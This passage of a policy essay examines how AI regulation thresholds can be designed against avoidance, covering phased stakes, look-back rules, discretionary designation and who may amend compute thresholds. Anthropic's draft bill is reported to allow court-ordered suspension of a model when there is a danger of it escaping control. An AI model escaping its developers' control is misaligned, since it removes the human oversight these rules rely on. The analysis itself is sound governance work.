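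The government could instead take half of only the value that comes from sales above $200 million. Its share would be 25% at $400 million in sales, 40% at $1 billion and 49% at $10 billion. The owners would always gain by growing, so there would no longer be a range of sales they would want to avoid. But the public would own much less of the companies just above the threshold.

Audits, fees and financial stakes are easy to phase in like this, but control is not. A government with 25% of the shares either can block a dangerous release or can't. The power to overrule the company therefore begins at some threshold, and a firm may still try to stay below it.

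Several smaller jumps would still help. An expected loss of 30% at a single threshold of 10^26 operations gives a developer reason to cancel any run between that threshold and 1.43 × 10^26. If lawmakers divided the loss into three equal jumps, spaced well apart, each would carry an expected loss of about 11%, and the first would discourage only runs up to 1.13 × 10^26. The developer would also have less reason to spend heavily on avoiding each jump. However, regulators would have to monitor three thresholds instead of one.

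Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but asked for more of these intermediate steps. It wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows from banking rules, recommends predictable escalation based on trailing metrics, meaning figures from past periods. A firm that spends $4 billion a year on AI could escape an annual limit of $3.3 billion by paying $800 million of December's bills in January. With a $10 billion limit over three years, the same delay would lower its total only from $12 billion to $11.2 billion. But trailing metrics react slowly to rapid growth. A laboratory that spent nothing two years ago, $1 billion last year and $8 billion this year would still be under the $10 billion limit.

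Banking regulation also offers a way to limit how far firms can understate their own risk. Banks used favourable assumptions in their internal models to make their assets look safer, so international regulators ruled that a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes a similar approach for AI, with stricter safety requirements for developers that test too little. This would reverse the usual incentive to avoid looking for danger, although someone would still have to judge whether the tests were any good.

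### Undoing recent transfers

A look-back rule lets the state reach transfers that a firm made before the trigger applied. A bankruptcy trustee can reverse earlier transfers, though a buyer who paid in good faith keeps some protection. Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, generally delays nursing-home coverage for applicants who gave away assets in the previous five years. The delay removes the applicant's gain but leaves the gift in place.

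Disregarding a transfer sometimes works better for AI than reversing it, because model weights are easy to copy. Even if a copy stays abroad, a regulator can count the model and the money spent on it as if the transfer had never happened. That would bring the developer under the trigger but would not recover the model.

If the state could reverse past deals, honest sellers would bear part of the cost. A buyer that pays $10 billion for an AI business, sees a 10% chance that the state will reverse the deal and expects to lose 40% of the price if that happens has an expected loss of $400 million, so it will probably ask for a discount. Firms could also plan around a published look-back period. If the limit is two years, a firm can move its assets 25 months before it expects to meet the trigger.

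Very long look-back periods would be risky in an American court. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld a tax change that reached back a little more than a year. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), it blocked a law that charged a company for the health care of miners it had employed decades earlier, though the justices in the majority disagreed about why.

### Designating a firm below the threshold

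A firm can't rely on staying just below a threshold if officials can designate it anyway. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the model's size, training data, test results and number of users, among other things.

The effect on avoidance depends on how likely designation is. Let d be the chance that officials designate a developer that has stopped at the threshold T, and L the share of its value that the owners would expect to lose. Going ahead to scale s then pays when:

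s > (1 − d × L) × T / (1 − L)

If L is 30% and officials have no discretion, a developer stops at T unless it plans to exceed 1.43T. If d is 50%, the cut-off falls to 1.21T. But a developer that had always planned to stay at T would also lose an expected 15% of its value. Officials could reduce that loss by designating only firms that showed signs of avoidance, if they could recognise the signs.

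### Who may change the threshold

S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would give Congress the final decision on replacing its threshold of 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if both chambers passed a joint resolution approving it and the president signed the resolution or Congress overrode a veto. A company that wanted a higher threshold could not get one by persuading an official alone, because members of Congress would have to approve the change openly.

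However, lawmakers can still strike a private bargain before an open vote. New York's legislature voted on the RAISE Act's revenue test only after its leaders had agreed on the change with the governor, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

The requirement would also slow corrections that nobody had lobbied for. S. 2938 provides no fast track for the joint resolution, so a minority in the Senate could hold it up. In September 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte called progress on his own AI legislation "frustratingly slow". Saxena reported that eleven bills had cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor.

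Delay matters because developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI roughly estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take about 4.4 × 10^24 in three years. If Congress had not lowered the threshold by then, a model with the same performance would fall far below it.

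The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself. The European Parliament or the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. This should allow a correction within a year, but it gives companies one main institution to lobby. The Commission also may not use the procedure promptly. Ansari still listed 10^25 as the figure in force in September 2026, the year after Erben and colleagues recommended raising it.

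*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) stresses that lawmakers must be able to change any threshold tied to audits. Its own definition of frontier AI adjusts automatically, because it covers systems whose general capabilities are no more than a year behind the best. A trigger based on that definition would need few amendments. But a developer could not be sure whether the trigger covered it without knowing what its rivals had built, and a dangerous model would no longer be covered once it was more than a year behind.

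Another option is to make the threshold easier to lower than to raise. An agency could lower it for a year at a time, but raising it or lowering it permanently would need a vote in Congress. That would make quiet lobbying for a higher threshold less useful and still let officials respond to a surprise. The FRONTIER Act does roughly the opposite, since it lets thresholds be raised but not lowered. If the threshold triggers state control, though, the power to lower it would also let the government take control of more companies.

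### Predictability and abuse

The main objection to broad rules and official discretion is that they make the law less predictable and easier to abuse. A company can't plan a $10 billion data centre without knowing whether the state will let it keep control. Officials might also threaten designation to settle an unrelated dispute. When a rule covers nearly every large company, its effect depends on which ones officials choose to pursue.

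This worry is more than theoretical, because Pentagon officials applied a label meant for security risks to Anthropic after a disagreement over contract terms. The US government also forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Supporters of discretion reply that the law can limit it. The statute can list the permitted grounds, name the one office that may act, require written reasons and give the firm a quick appeal. In the EU, a provider can challenge a designation in court, and after six months it can ask the Commission to reconsider.

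Anthropic's draft bill goes further by requiring a judge's prior approval. Only the Commerce Department could seek a model's suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order it. The danger would have to be imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. A judge can issue an emergency order within hours, so prior approval need not cause much delay if the department has its evidence ready.

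Anthropic's two lawsuits suggest that such limits can contain abuse if the statute is narrowly worded and judges act early. The company won under the narrower statute, getting an injunction within a month, but got no interim relief under the broader one and lost. A designation power for AI would therefore need narrow grounds and an early hearing, because the state might copy a firm's models before the firm won its appeal.

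Regulators could also rule in advance, as American tax officials do when they tell a taxpayer how the law will apply to a planned transaction. A developer could describe its next training run and receive a binding decision on whether the trigger would apply. This would restore much of the predictability that discretion removes and give the government an early record of the developer's plans. It would also help firms looking for the exact edge of the rule, so the decision should lapse if the developer departs from what it described.
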